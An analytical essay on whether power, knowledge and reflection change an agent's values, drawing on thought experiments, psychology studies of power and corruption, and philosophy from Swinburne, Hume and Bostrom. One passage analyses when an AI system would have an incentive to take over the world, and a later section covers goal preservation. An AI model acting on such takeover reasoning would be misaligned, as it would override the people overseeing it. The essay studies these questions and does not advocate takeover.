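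### When force stops being useful

Hanson would risk a fight to get the ring, but once he had it he would sit down and ask for advice. His values needn't change in between, because he has a reason to fight only while other people might take the ring.

In an example with invented numbers, a king wants more water, and the only spring belongs to the people of the next valley. He values having the water at 100, using force on his neighbours at −20 whether or not it succeeds, and staying at home at 0.

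- With a small army he has a one in ten chance of taking the spring. Attacking is worth $0.1 \times 100 - 20 = -10$, so he stays at home.
- With a large army he has a nine in ten chance. Attacking is worth $0.9 \times 100 - 20 = 70$, so he invades.
- With unlimited power he can will a new spring into his own valley, which is worth 100. Seizing the old one would be worth 80, so he leaves his neighbours alone.

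An agent's conduct need not worsen steadily as its power grows, because coercion can serve its goals at intermediate levels of power and be unnecessary at unlimited power. The king behaves worse with a large army than with a small one, then better again with unlimited power, though his values are the same throughout. Someone who saw him only with the two armies might conclude that he gets worse as he gets stronger and expect unlimited power to make him worse still.

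This depends on what the king wants. If he were indifferent to using force, he would have no reason to prefer the new spring to the old one, and his neighbours' safety would depend on a whim. If he wanted to see them kneel, unlimited power would make things worse for them, because nothing could stop him. Even a slight dislike of force would be enough to protect them when he can get the water without it.

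According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an AI system's incentive to take over the world depends on its chance of success, how bad failure would be for it, how much it objects to the steps along the way, and how much better off it would be than under the best peaceful alternative. If a takeover is nearly certain to succeed and there are many ways to do it, a little ambition may be enough. If success is doubtful, all four factors matter. An AI system that cooperates while it is weak may therefore be like the king with the small army. His example also suggests that an agent may be most dangerous when it is strong enough to win a fight but still has something to gain from one.

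### People who agree until the stakes are extreme

Even if force becomes unnecessary, an agent with unlimited power still has to decide what to make of the world. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether people who get along well now would be happy with each other's decisions about this. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that an all-powerful AI with nearly all of our values, but without one important part, could make a future that is worthless to us. An AI that didn't mind boredom, for example, might repeat a single excellent experience for eternity.

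Suppose two sets of values give similar ratings to the outcomes people ordinarily face. A powerful agent with one of these sets searches a far larger range of outcomes for the one it rates highest. In that larger range the two sets of ratings may no longer be correlated, so the agent's best outcome may be no better by the other set than an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anybody. Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the ratings diverge.

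He then points out that the argument applies to any two agents with slightly different values, including two people. He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but if you stay on, the Red Line ends in Richmond and the Green Line in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that it's good to give to charity and bad to steal from the poor. Alexander suggests that if each group took its principles to the limit, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin and the believers might spend all their time singing songs of praise.

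Carlsmith also gives examples of conflicting values among humans. Yudkowsky thinks that endlessly repeating one experience would make the future worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with it. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want to reduce suffering, but with unlimited power the former would aim for bliss and the latter for nothingness. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, which puts them in conflict even when they have no philosophical disagreement.

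Carlsmith describes the idea that people would agree if they thought for long enough as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without it, each person might have to regard everyone else as a "paperclipper", after the imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips. A person's own values might also shift slightly when he reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion, in which case he could trust only his present self. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He presents it as what follows from certain assumptions if nothing softens them, and he thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips.

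He suggests that the trouble comes largely from imagining anyone as a dictator. People have never all had the same values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances mean they don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with total power. But dividing power isn't sufficient by itself, because good people need enough of it to protect themselves.

In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader objected that if it is bad for you when the world gains powerful agents who don't share your values, then ordinary population growth is bad for you too, because each new person reduces your share of power. Yet you are probably better off among 8 billion people than among 800 million, since more people means more invention and trade. This is a good objection to the idea that different values are always a threat, but it has less force against Carlsmith because nobody in a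 growing population has unlimited power. Another reader made a similar point in reply.

Other readers thought that people's values might not diverge so badly. One pointed out that I may partly want you to get what you want, in which case my values follow yours however far you take them. This is probably true of most people to some degree, although the reader admitted that it might not survive long reflection. Another imagined a world where everybody wants plenty of tasty food and nobody cares whether others starve. They could all still support a machine that fed everyone, because each of them can have enough. P's cap of 10 works the same way, but it wouldn't help people who want to be richer than everyone else, since they can't all be.

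A different reader doubted that people would follow their moral theories at all. On this view, people mostly use these theories to justify what they already feel inclined to do, and someone who gained great power would revise their theory before filling the universe with rats. If so, comparing where the theories lead exaggerates how far people would diverge.

### How far to believe the answers

When someone says what he would do with unlimited power, he may be describing what he wants now or predicting what he would do then. He is a better authority on what he wants now. One reader of the 2008 post thought the prediction worthless, because a person with unlimited power would see and understand so much more that he would no longer be the same person. The definition of unlimited power doesn't include new knowledge, so this objection doesn't hold in general, but it is a fair warning about anyone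 who would use the power to remake his own mind.

Honesty doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Another reader quoted a passage about a young revolutionary who sincerely believes he will set things right once he has power, but who comes to resemble the corrupt rulers he replaced. He is an R who doesn't foresee his change. Asking him more questions won't help, because he would answer them all as P would. Psychologists have tried to measure in the laboratory whether power does this to people.

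People also have reasons to give attractive answers, and they give up nothing by answering a hypothetical question generously. A generous answer is more believable if the speaker will commit to it. Someone who says he would keep 10 and give away 990 should have little objection to signing a promise to do so, unless he can name something he expects to learn first. His conduct after a smaller obstacle went away is also evidence, for example whether he was kinder to a rival once the rival could no longer hurt him. This is still conduct under limits, but it tests the particular excuse his answer depends on.

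Asking what someone would do with unlimited power may be most useful to the person who answers. The answer can correct a mistaken idea of what they want now, even if it poorly predicts what they would do with the power. One reader compared this to checking a map when you believe that the meaning of life is to travel west. If you look at the land hundreds of miles to the west and find that you wouldn't like it there, you have reason to ask why you wanted to go west, and you may find that north would suit you better.

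## Judging whether power changes the person who holds it

In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". Acton thought Creighton's history of the popes had been too forgiving of them. If Acton was right, most people are like R, the agent whose values change once it is rich, and unlimited power would corrupt almost anyone.

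Two other explanations fit the same record of bad rulers. Power may only reveal what someone already wanted, which is Glaucon's view of the shepherd with the ring. Or the people most inclined to abuse power may work hardest to get it, so that rulers are worse than their subjects even if power changes nobody. In a popular variant of the first explanation, power amplifies existing tendencies. This is partly a claim about change, since a man whose mild greed has become intense has somewhat different values than before.

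It is very hard to choose between these explanations by studying one ruler's life. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* examines why Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, seemed to many Turks to change from a man of the people into a tyrant. After corruption charges, protests and a coup attempt, his government used force against civilians, and he imprisoned police officers, prosecutors, journalists and generals. Power may have changed him, or he may always have been willing to act this way, and that willingness may have helped him rise. Fear of another coup could also explain much of his behavior.

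The hypotheses do differ in what researchers should find if they could run the right comparisons:

| Comparison | Power corrupts | Power reveals | Power attracts abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give power to people at random | Most behave worse | Each does what he already wanted, so some behave better and some worse | Only the usual few abuse it |
| Measure a person's values before and after | They differ | They match | They match |
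| Compare people who seek power with people who don't | No difference at the start | No difference at the start | The seekers are worse at the start |

More than one hypothesis could be true at once. Assigning power at random removes the effect of who seeks it, but an experimenter still needs to know what people wanted beforehand to tell whether power corrupted them or revealed values they already had.

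### A disposition that only power triggers

In 2008 Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary explanation of why sincere idealists so often go bad. A tribal chief who used his position to take more wives and feed his own children better would leave more descendants. But nobody would make a man chief if he announced this plan, and people aren't perfect liars. Evolution could therefore have favoured people who honestly believe the old leaders are corrupt, and who come to enjoy power only once they have it. A young revolutionary of this kind has no secret plan to have more children, but once he has power he feels he deserves some reward for his work.

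Yudkowsky says he once felt this. A reporter had written an unkind article about him, and while writing his own account he realised he could make the reporter look bad and nobody would challenge him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure, and he sat still for a few minutes until it passed. He thinks people can beat the temptation, but that this is no reason to trust yourself with power. This is one anecdote from a man who already held the theory, so it isn't much evidence. One of his readers pointed out that any agent with goals has a use for the power to achieve them, so evolution is needed only to explain why people enjoy power over other people. Another suggested that Stalin may already have thought his ideals were worth mass imprisonment before he had any power, in which case power only let him act on them.

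If the evolutionary account is true, the revolutionary was always disposed to want a tyrant's privileges once he had power. Power still changed his values rather than revealing them, because before he won he didn't want those privileges at all. A disposition to acquire a value is different from the value itself, just as having a peanut allergy is different from being ill: a man who has never eaten a peanut may have had the allergy all his life without being ill all his life. If every such disposition counted as a value, nobody's values could ever change, because a person must already be capable of coming to want whatever he later wants.

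On this account, the revolutionary's values really do change, but the disposition that causes the change is stable. Someone predicting what he will do in office needs to know that disposition more than his present wants.

### More options and more followers

Most experiments on power change several things at once, but Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, varied two of them separately. They randomly made some business students leaders and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, and either three or four ways to divide money. By default, the leader got €11 and each follower €9.50. A "prosocial" option cost the leader €0.50 and made everyone's pay equal when there was one follower. An "antisocial" option gave the leader another €2.50 and cost the followers €3 in total. Only leaders with four options could choose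 a "very antisocial" one, which gave them another €7.50 and cost the followers €9, so a single follower would be left with €0.50.

Adding a fourth option roughly doubled the share of leaders who took money from their followers, from 25% (19 of 76) to 51% (37 of 73). Of those 37 leaders, 16 picked the new option.

These counts could arise without any change in values. If the two groups rank the options in the same way, as random assignment should roughly ensure, a new option can draw people away from the old ones but can't make an old one more popular. The ordinary antisocial option rose only from 25% to 29%, which could easily be chance. The new option didn't draw people mainly from the ordinary antisocial one, perhaps because some students disliked taking anything from a follower and thought €2.50 too little to make up for it, but €7.50 enough. Giurge and colleagues consider whether the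 very antisocial option made the antisocial one look mild by comparison. They doubt it because so few extra leaders chose the antisocial option, though the counts would look the same if some students had moved into it while others moved out.

Leaders with three followers scored lower on a test of moral reasoning than leaders with one, but they weren't more selfish with the money. The test, which they took before choosing, was based on three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. The score is the percentage of weight a person gives to principles such as justice and the common good. The average was 39, and leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, roughly half a standard deviation. Of the leaders with three followers, 36% took from their followers, compared with 39% of leaders with one.

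The extra option changed what the students did and the extra followers changed how they reasoned, but neither had a detectable effect on the other measure. Giurge and colleagues found signs that having more followers made students more selfish by making their reasoning less principled, but only in an exploratory analysis, and the result disappeared when they controlled for age, gender and a few other things. The effect of the extra option also lost statistical significance when they put back the leaders they had excluded because very small sessions threatened anonymity.

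Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* describes a bribery game that gave a similar result to the extra payout option. Members of a group could offer their leader bribes, and the leader could accept, do nothing, or punish a member by taking away points. Leaders who could punish more heavily were about twice as likely to accept bribes. They may have been greedier, but members also have more reason to bribe a leader who can punish them heavily.

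One experiment comes closest to observing a change in values, because it measured people's principles twice. According to *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an online review of this research, Rustichini and Villeval asked people in 2012 what division of money would be fair in three games. A week later, they played the games for real money and then answered the questions again. Many had adjusted their idea of fairness to fit what they had done, mainly those who had behaved more selfishly and had more bargaining power. This looks like corruption, but some of them may have wanted the money all along and changed only how they justified taking it.

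### Whether earlier character decides the direction

If power reveals or amplifies existing traits, its effect should depend on what people were like before. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Does power corrupt or enable?* using moral identity, which is how much it matters to a person to be generous, fair and so on. According to Smithsonian's *Why Power Corrupts*, the researchers scored 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates on moral identity, then had some participants write about a time when they had felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. The undergraduates shared a pool of 500 points. Each could take up to ten, and every point taken improved that person's chance of winning $100.

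People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, and people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful also made those with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a situation and those with a weak one less aware. This change in perspective fits amplification best. Corruption alone can't explain why some people became less selfish, and simple revelation doesn't explain why feeling powerful changed what people noticed.

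Character also matters among people who already hold power. *Are Guilt-Prone Power-Holders Less Corrupt?*, by Hu, Qiu and colleagues, reports two online experiments with 2,082 people. Power-holders who feel guilt easily were less willing to take bribes, especially when the harm was obvious. This is useful to anyone choosing officials, but it doesn't show whether power revealed their character, since guilt-prone people may behave better without power too.

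Culture also seems to affect the direction in which power changes people. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies with 447 people, plus a meta-analysis, comparing samples from Britain and China. They measured attitudes to corruption, abuse of discretion and willingness to take bribes. Power went with more corruption among people with an individualist outlook, but with less among those with a collectivist outlook, who put more weight on the group. Nautilus reports a similar contrast within the United States, where feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less selfish.

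Collectivists aren't necessarily more honest. *Greasing the Palm* reports, from cross-national data and an experiment, that collectivism makes people more willing to offer bribes to business partners abroad, because they feel less responsible for what they do. The two findings could both be true, since offering a bribe isn't the same act as taking one, and *Greasing the Palm* compares cultures rather than people with and without power.

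### What the large reviews measured

Most psychologists of power have worked with a theory in which power changes mood and attention first. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003) that people with power feel better, notice rewards, think more automatically and act with less restraint, while people without it feel worse, notice threats and hold back. A meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), supports the theory, using 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples and 269,534 participants. Power was more strongly linked to going after things than to holding back less, and it affected behaviour largely through feelings.

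The press summary from Sabey's university, *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business), goes further. In it, Sabey compares power to caffeine and says that it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". The summary links power to helping and speaking up, and also to aggression and sexual harassment. But we would see the same links if power made everyone a little bolder in everything. If power magnifies existing traits, it should make kind people kinder and cruel people crueller, as DeCelles and colleagues found in their much smaller samples. The meta-analysis tested propositions about attention, thinking, mood and restraint, none of which compares what people were like before they gained power with what they did afterwards.

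How powerful people feel can also differ from how much power they have. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) pooled 261 effects from 245 samples and found that people's sense of their own power explained their behaviour better than their actual power did. A high position made people feel powerful, which made them bolder, but its effect apart from that feeling was to make them more restrained.

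Other reviews directly examine whether powerful people treat others worse, and their results conflict. Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples and found that power is associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, meaning the respect a person gets from others, is associated with less. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power does more than status to increase helpful acts that do nothing for the helper's own status. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect of induced power on helping.

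That average hides a large difference. Zhu and colleagues report results as Hedges' $g$, the gap between the high-power and low-power groups in standard deviations:

| Situation | Number of effects | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people could see the help | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Nobody could see it | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| The request appealed to the helper's own interest | 11 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
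| The request appealed to other people's interests | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |

People who felt powerful helped more when somebody was watching and perhaps less when nobody was, as Glaucon would have expected. They may simply have cared more about their reputation. These estimates rest on few effects, and more than a dozen entries in the published list of effects lie outside their own confidence intervals, apparently because somebody reversed a sign in one column but not the other. I trust the contrast between public and private help more than the exact effect sizes.

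### Powerlessness and sour grapes

Lacking power can make people dishonest too. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves. This is probably because they have more to gain from seeming impressive. If so, giving them power would make them more honest without changing their values, just as unlimited money would have saved Mr A's wife. The finding also complicates the experiments, because many of them compare a high-power group with a low-power group, and any difference might come entirely from the effects of powerlessness.

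Powerlessness can change what people want as well as what they do. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning a want that has unintentionally shrunk to fit what is possible. He distinguishes it from deliberately training yourself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning by experience that you don't care for something. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the obstacle goes away. For example, a woman who wanted to be a doctor, but whose family would pay only for her brothers' education, might say at forty that medicine never interested her, then apply to medical school at fifty after inheriting some money.

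The formula for choice treats an agent's values $V$ and its option set $O$ as separate. Adaptive preferences show that they aren't separate in people, because the number of options people have affects how they rank them. The inheritance changed what she wanted from the year before, but it also restored something she had wanted in her youth. It would be misleading to say the inheritance revealed this want if she really had stopped having it, and absurd to say it corrupted her.

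If someone gained unlimited power, many wants of this kind might return at once, and some would be less innocent than wanting medicine. A man who gave up on revenge because his enemy was out of reach may find that he never quite forgave him. Other wants would presumably fade, since people sometimes want a thing because they can't have it.

### From a laboratory role to unlimited power

Much of this research asks people to remember having power, or tells them that they are the manager. Participants can guess what the researcher expects and oblige. Giurge and colleagues cite a review, *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015), for this criticism, and because of it they never told their leaders that others had more or fewer options. Still, *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) found that priming, which means activating an idea in someone's mind before measuring what they do, had a moderate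 average effect on behaviour across many studies. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between giving people real control, having them recall it and merely exposing them to the idea. But their overall effect was close to zero, so this doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

Individual results in psychology often fail to replicate. *What Meta-Analyses Reveal* attributes this to samples too small to detect the effects and to true effects that vary widely between studies. So we shouldn't rely heavily on any single experiment here, including those on moral identity and on followers.

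Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data, co-wrote several papers on power with Joris Lammers. One reported that powerful people condemned cheating more strictly and cheated more themselves. Lammers says the committee investigating Stapel cleared all of Lammers's work on power, because he or colleagues other than Stapel had collected the data. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* repeats his statement but tells readers to check any paper connected with Stapel. The absence of fraud wouldn't show that the results replicate, and later researchers, including Giurge and colleagues, still cite this work to support their theories.

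Studies of real leaders avoid the artificial roles, but nobody assigns presidents or chief executives at random. Fair Observer's *Power Paradox* argues that power weakens compassion and gratitude. Its author first tested this by comparing social classes, but richer people differ from poorer ones in far more than power. The evidence is mixed on whether bad people get power more often. *On the Road to Power*, by Scholl, Rapp and colleagues, found that people grant more power to those who show benevolence and integrity. This counts against the idea that power mostly goes to the ruthless, although ruthless people can also appear benevolent and honest. Van Kleef and colleagues found in 2011 that people who break small rules, for example by dropping cigarette ash on the floor, seem more powerful to onlookers.

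Even a perfect laboratory study would give people far less than unlimited power. The greediest student leader went home with €18.50. He held his position for part of an afternoon, without years of flattery, and the experimenters could have stopped him at any time. Like the king who wanted water, he would not have needed to take from anyone if his power had been unlimited. Acton's claim about absolute power may be true, but nobody can establish it by extrapolating from the difference between three payout options and four.

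### Which findings depend on a human mind

Much of this evidence is about human psychology. Sabey's meta-analysis traces the effects of power mostly to feelings such as pride and fear. Guilt, moral identity and a collectivist upbringing are human characteristics, and Yudkowsky's explanation depends on what helped our ancestors have children. An agent that didn't evolve this way and has nothing like these feelings might not change at all when it gained power, or it might change in a way that no human does. The experiments give no grounds for predicting either outcome.

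The effect of a longer list of options, by contrast, follows from the formula for choice. That formula assumes nothing about human psychology, so we would know the effect even without experiments on students.

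## Judging whether knowledge and reflection would change an agent's values

The experiments on power can't show how a mind unlike ours would change, but some philosophers think that knowledge would improve the values of any agent that could reason. Richard Swinburne gives the clearest argument for this while explaining why God must be good. He is describing a being that has always known everything, but we can also apply his argument to an agent that gains knowledge. If the argument is sound, an agent that came to know everything and could be moved only by reasons would become good, whatever it had wanted before.

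### Swinburne's argument

Bowen (2012), in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, published a series of emails in which he reworded the argument until Swinburne approved it. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. An all-knowing person knows whether any action is the best one open to them, one of several equally good best ones, merely good, or bad.
2. A perfectly free person does what they believe is the best action. If several are equally best they do one of those, and if there is no best they do a good one. They never do what they believe is bad.
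3. One person could be both all-knowing and perfectly free.
4. Such a person would always do the best action, or an equal best, or a good one where there is no best, and would never do a bad one. This is what Swinburne means by perfect goodness.

Here, a person is "perfectly free" if and only if his actions are "governed by reason alone", a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* quotes from Swinburne. A man who knows he should apologise but is too proud to do it isn't perfectly free in this sense, even if nobody is stopping him.

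According to *The Perfect Goodness of God* (2013), Bowen's later attempt to restate the argument, Swinburne's official aim is only to show that the idea of a perfectly good person is coherent. But the inference from knowledge and freedom to goodness would matter even to someone who doesn't believe in God.

None of the steps mentions unlimited power. Swinburne had suggested a premise that an omnipotent being can do the actions it judges best, but Bowen left it out because nobody ought to do what they can't do, so an all-knowing being that judges an action best for it to do must be able to do it. We can see what each attribute contributes by imagining a doctor in a town with an epidemic.

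| What the doctor has | What she does |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge and perfect freedom, but ordinary power | Treats as many people as her medicine allows, and some die |
| Full knowledge and unlimited power, but a grudge against one family | Cures everyone else, knowing that she should cure the family too |
| Perfect freedom and unlimited power, but a sincere belief that foreigners don't matter | Cures only her fellow citizens |
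| All three | Cures everyone, if that is best |

The first doctor saves fewer people than the last, but she is just as good, because knowledge and freedom from non-rational desire make a doctor good, while power lets her carry out what she has decided.

Swinburne sometimes seems to give power a larger role, but his argument still depends on knowledge and freedom. Swinburne (2023), in *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"*, says that we can derive God's perfect goodness from the idea of an essentially everlasting omnipotent being. Wynn (2022), in *Some Reflections on Richard's Swinburne's 'God's Moral Goodness'*, explains that Swinburne thinks the simplest explanation of the universe is a single agent with no limits on its power, length of life or knowledge, and no non-rational influences on its will. Perfect goodness follows from the absence of ignorance and non-rational influence.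 Simplicity may be a reason to expect a creator to be free of non-rational influences, but it gives us no reason to expect the same of a human who gains unlimited power.

Mawson (2005), in *Freedom, human and divine*, makes a better case for power. He had argued earlier that God never needs wicked means, and he now adds that God never runs short of anything. He imagines a tutor who has given his pupils all the tutorials he owes them. The tutor could give more, but the pub would close before he got there, so he reasonably goes for a drink. With unlimited time he would do both. Mawson thinks that unlimited power and knowledge together make God unable to want anything less than the best, since nobody wants to do less than the best for its own sake.

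Scarcity explains much of the difference between what people do and the best they could do. But the tutor cares about his pupils and his beer just as much in both cases, so only his options change. Mawson's last step also needs more support. Some agents, like Morriston's D, want suffering for its own sake, even if nobody wants a thing because it is bad.

### Whether moral knowledge exists and whether it motivates

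The first step assumes that there are truths about which actions are good. Swinburne defends this in a 2008 essay, *God and morality*. He argues that two possible worlds exactly alike in every non-moral way couldn't differ morally. If capital punishment is bad in one world but not in another, there must be some non-moral difference between them, such as whether it deters murderers. He concludes that there are necessary truths of the form "if an action has these non-moral properties, it is good".

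Swinburne's argument requires that there are moral truths, and the claim that two identical worlds never differ morally doesn't establish this. Someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad can accept the claim, because on that view neither world has any moral properties. If there are no moral truths, an all-knowing being knows that there are none, and it can't use its knowledge to determine what it should do.

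Other philosophers use disagreement as evidence against moral truth. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* sets out their thesis that if some moral disagreements would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts, there are no objective moral facts. Swinburne replies that disagreement doesn't show that nobody can discern the truth. He thinks people can settle many disputes by reflective equilibrium, adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. He is right that present disagreement proves little, since nobody today is fully informed. But reflective equilibrium starts from the judgements a person already has, and someone who starts with cruel ones might end up with a consistent but cruel system.

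Even someone who accepts moral truths may doubt that they give every agent the same reasons. Murphy (2022), a theist, denies in *God is not Best-Acting* that God always does what is best. As Swinburne reports his view, nothing requires God to follow the morality that obliges humans to look after one another's welfare. Swinburne answers that the same general principles apply to God and humans, but that how they apply depends on the agent's power, knowledge and freedom. This seems right in ordinary cases. A passer-by who can't swim has no duty to jump into a river after a drowning child, but she would gain one if she learned to swim. More power can therefore change what an agent ought to do without changing its principles.

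The second step, from belief to action, is true by Swinburne's definition, because someone who acts on a grudge isn't perfectly free. The step therefore applies only to agents that are already perfectly free. A judge might learn everything about prison and still enjoy sending people there. To predict that knowledge would reform him, we have to assume that recognising a moral truth motivates people. Internalists accept this assumption, whereas externalists think a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. Even if internalists are right, knowledge might not reform the judge, because he might feel some reluctance and still enjoy himself.

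Morriston objects to calling the being Swinburne describes free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Morriston's example of Bonnie Chance, a person who comes into existence by pure chance with a nature that prevents her from ever choosing against reason or morality. Morriston thinks her nature is responsible for her good behaviour and that she isn't acting freely. Whether she is free may affect how much praise she deserves, but it doesn't affect the prediction of good behaviour.

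Even if every step is sound, much remains open. Swinburne points out that if solar systems are good, however many God made, he could have done better by making more. Many choices under unlimited power would likewise have no best option. Wynn suggests that God has preferences among equally good worlds, such as a particular fondness for human beings. Swinburne replies that this only moves the arbitrariness from God's actions to his nature. In either case, two perfectly good beings with unlimited power could make very different universes.

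### Intelligence without good values

David Hume thought that reason could never supply values by itself. People use reason to learn what is true and how to get what they want, and he thought a want could be criticized only if it depended on a false belief or a mistake about means. He said it wouldn't be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. If he was right, learning and reasoning would correct the agent's beliefs $B$ in the formula for choice but leave its values $V$ unchanged. A Humean might also expect Swinburne's perfectly free being to do nothing, because its only desires would be those supplied by reason, and reason supplies none.

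In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar conclusion about AI systems. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system might be far better than any human at all of these and have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. The formula shows why this is plausible. An agent searches its options for the one with the highest rating, and a better search finds a higher-rated option whatever the ratings are.

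The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't have a goal it couldn't represent, and an agent whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, though people sometimes read his orthogonality thesis as a denial of moral truth. Even if such facts exist, a system could plan brilliantly without being able to understand them, or it could have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. So Bostrom could be right that a brilliant planner with trivial goals is possible, and Swinburne could also be right that a being who knew every moral truth and responded only to reasons would be good. Neither view settles whether getting better at planning tends to make an agent understand moral truths and care about them.

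David Chalmers explained why this matters in *The Singularity* (2010), which considers AI systems that design more intelligent successors. If Hume is right, greater intelligence doesn't limit what a system might want for its own sake, so the values of later systems depend on what people build into the early ones and how faithfully each generation passes it on. Kant thought that immoral action conflicts with reason. If he is right, a sufficiently rational system might arrive at moral values that nobody had given it. Its designers might not welcome this, since their own values might be irrational.

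These views are hard to test by looking at people. Plenty of highly intelligent people have done terrible things, which fits Hume's view, but a Kantian can say that they were good at planning and still not fully rational. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle whether a particular agent's values would change either, because it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist. A system that cared only about sand might be possible at every level of intelligence, but any actual system might lose interest in sand as it became more intelligent.

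### An agent that can rewrite its own values

One reason to expect an agent's values to stay the same is that it would protect them. Steve Omohundro argued for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and considers a change that would make it enjoy burning them. Suppose it rates a future in which it goes on looking after its library at 100. If it changes, it will burn most of the library, and it rates that future at 20. Its later self might be delighted with the fire, but the agent is choosing now and uses the values it has now:

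$$V_{\text{now}}(\text{keep}) = 100 \;>\; V_{\text{now}}(\text{change}) = 20$$

The agent keeps its values. R reasoned this way when it signed a binding promise before it became rich. The agent needs no special attachment to its values to make this choice, since it protects them for the same reason it would lock the library door.

As with R's promise, the agent has to foresee the change and judge it by its present values. It also has to care about the future and be able to prevent the change.

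Unlimited power would make it easier for an agent to preserve its values, since nobody else could alter them and the agent could will them to stay the same. It would also make preserving them less important. An agent that loves books, for example, could will that its library survive no matter what, even if the agent itself later wanted to burn it down. The agent would then lose little if its values changed, unless it also cared about who looked after the books.

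Even when all these conditions hold, there are exceptions, such as an agent that has wants about its own wants. Suppose a man enjoys his brother's failures and is ashamed of it. By his present values, a future in which he keeps enjoying them is worth 100. If he stopped being envious, he would lose most of that enjoyment, leaving 20, but being free of envy is worth another 90 to him. The total is 110, so he changes. He would be among the people most likely to use unlimited power on themselves.

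Another exception is an agent with inconsistent values. For example, a woman might prefer a house by the sea to one near her office, the one near her office to one near her parents, and the one near her parents to the one by the sea. No set of ratings fits these preferences, so she can't work out which change would score highest. If she paid a small fee each time she moved to a house she preferred, she would end up back where she started with less money. She has a reason to drop one of the preferences, but her preferences don't determine which one. Two copies of her could resolve this differently and end up living in different places.

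Some agents already want to defer to what they would conclude after more thought. Hanson may have been one, since he said he would think very carefully once he had the ring. If such an agent reflects and decides that animals matter as much as people, it will treat animals very differently. Whether its values have changed depends on what it wanted before. If it wanted to do whatever is right, and cared for people only because it thought that was right, it has learned something but kept its deepest value. If it also cared about people for their own sake and now cares less, it has lost a value too.

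An agent might also change its values to gain other people's trust. For example, suppose a merchant who cares only about profit wants to trade with people who can read motives. They refuse, and he earns 20. If he really became honest, they would trade with him and he would earn 70. He prefers 70 by his present values, so he makes himself honest. This works only if the others can tell real honesty from pretence, because otherwise he would do better by pretending.

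An agent with unlimited power doesn't need anyone's trust, so it wouldn't have this reason to change. But the merchant may have become honest while he was still weak. If he later gained unlimited power, he would stay honest unless he wanted to undo the change, and an honest man probably wouldn't want to. So agents trusted with power could turn out better than their original goals would suggest, if the people who trusted them were good at judging motives.

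### People who don't protect their values

Humans are poor examples of goal preservation. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that human values are malleable and describes three ways they change. People may replace a value, as when someone comes to care about animals and gives up meat. They may add one, such as compassion, while keeping the rest. Or they may refine one, for example by deciding that honesty forbids misleading people as well as lying to them.

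Ammann's main argument is that people have limited minds, so they can't already have a view about every situation they meet. When they form a view about a new situation, their values change. This limits the argument about protecting values, because unlimited power would offer an agent unfamiliar outcomes, and the agent has nothing to protect where it has no view yet.

Ammann also uses two accounts from other philosophers. L. A. Paul describes transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change what a person cares about in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. Agnes Callard describes aspiration, in which someone tries to acquire a value they only partly grasp, for example by listening to difficult music in the hope of coming to love it. Omohundro's book lover would be suspicious of both. Ammann points out that most people don't go out of their way to avoid transformative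 experiences. They may be unable to foresee the change, or they may think their later selves will be better judges.

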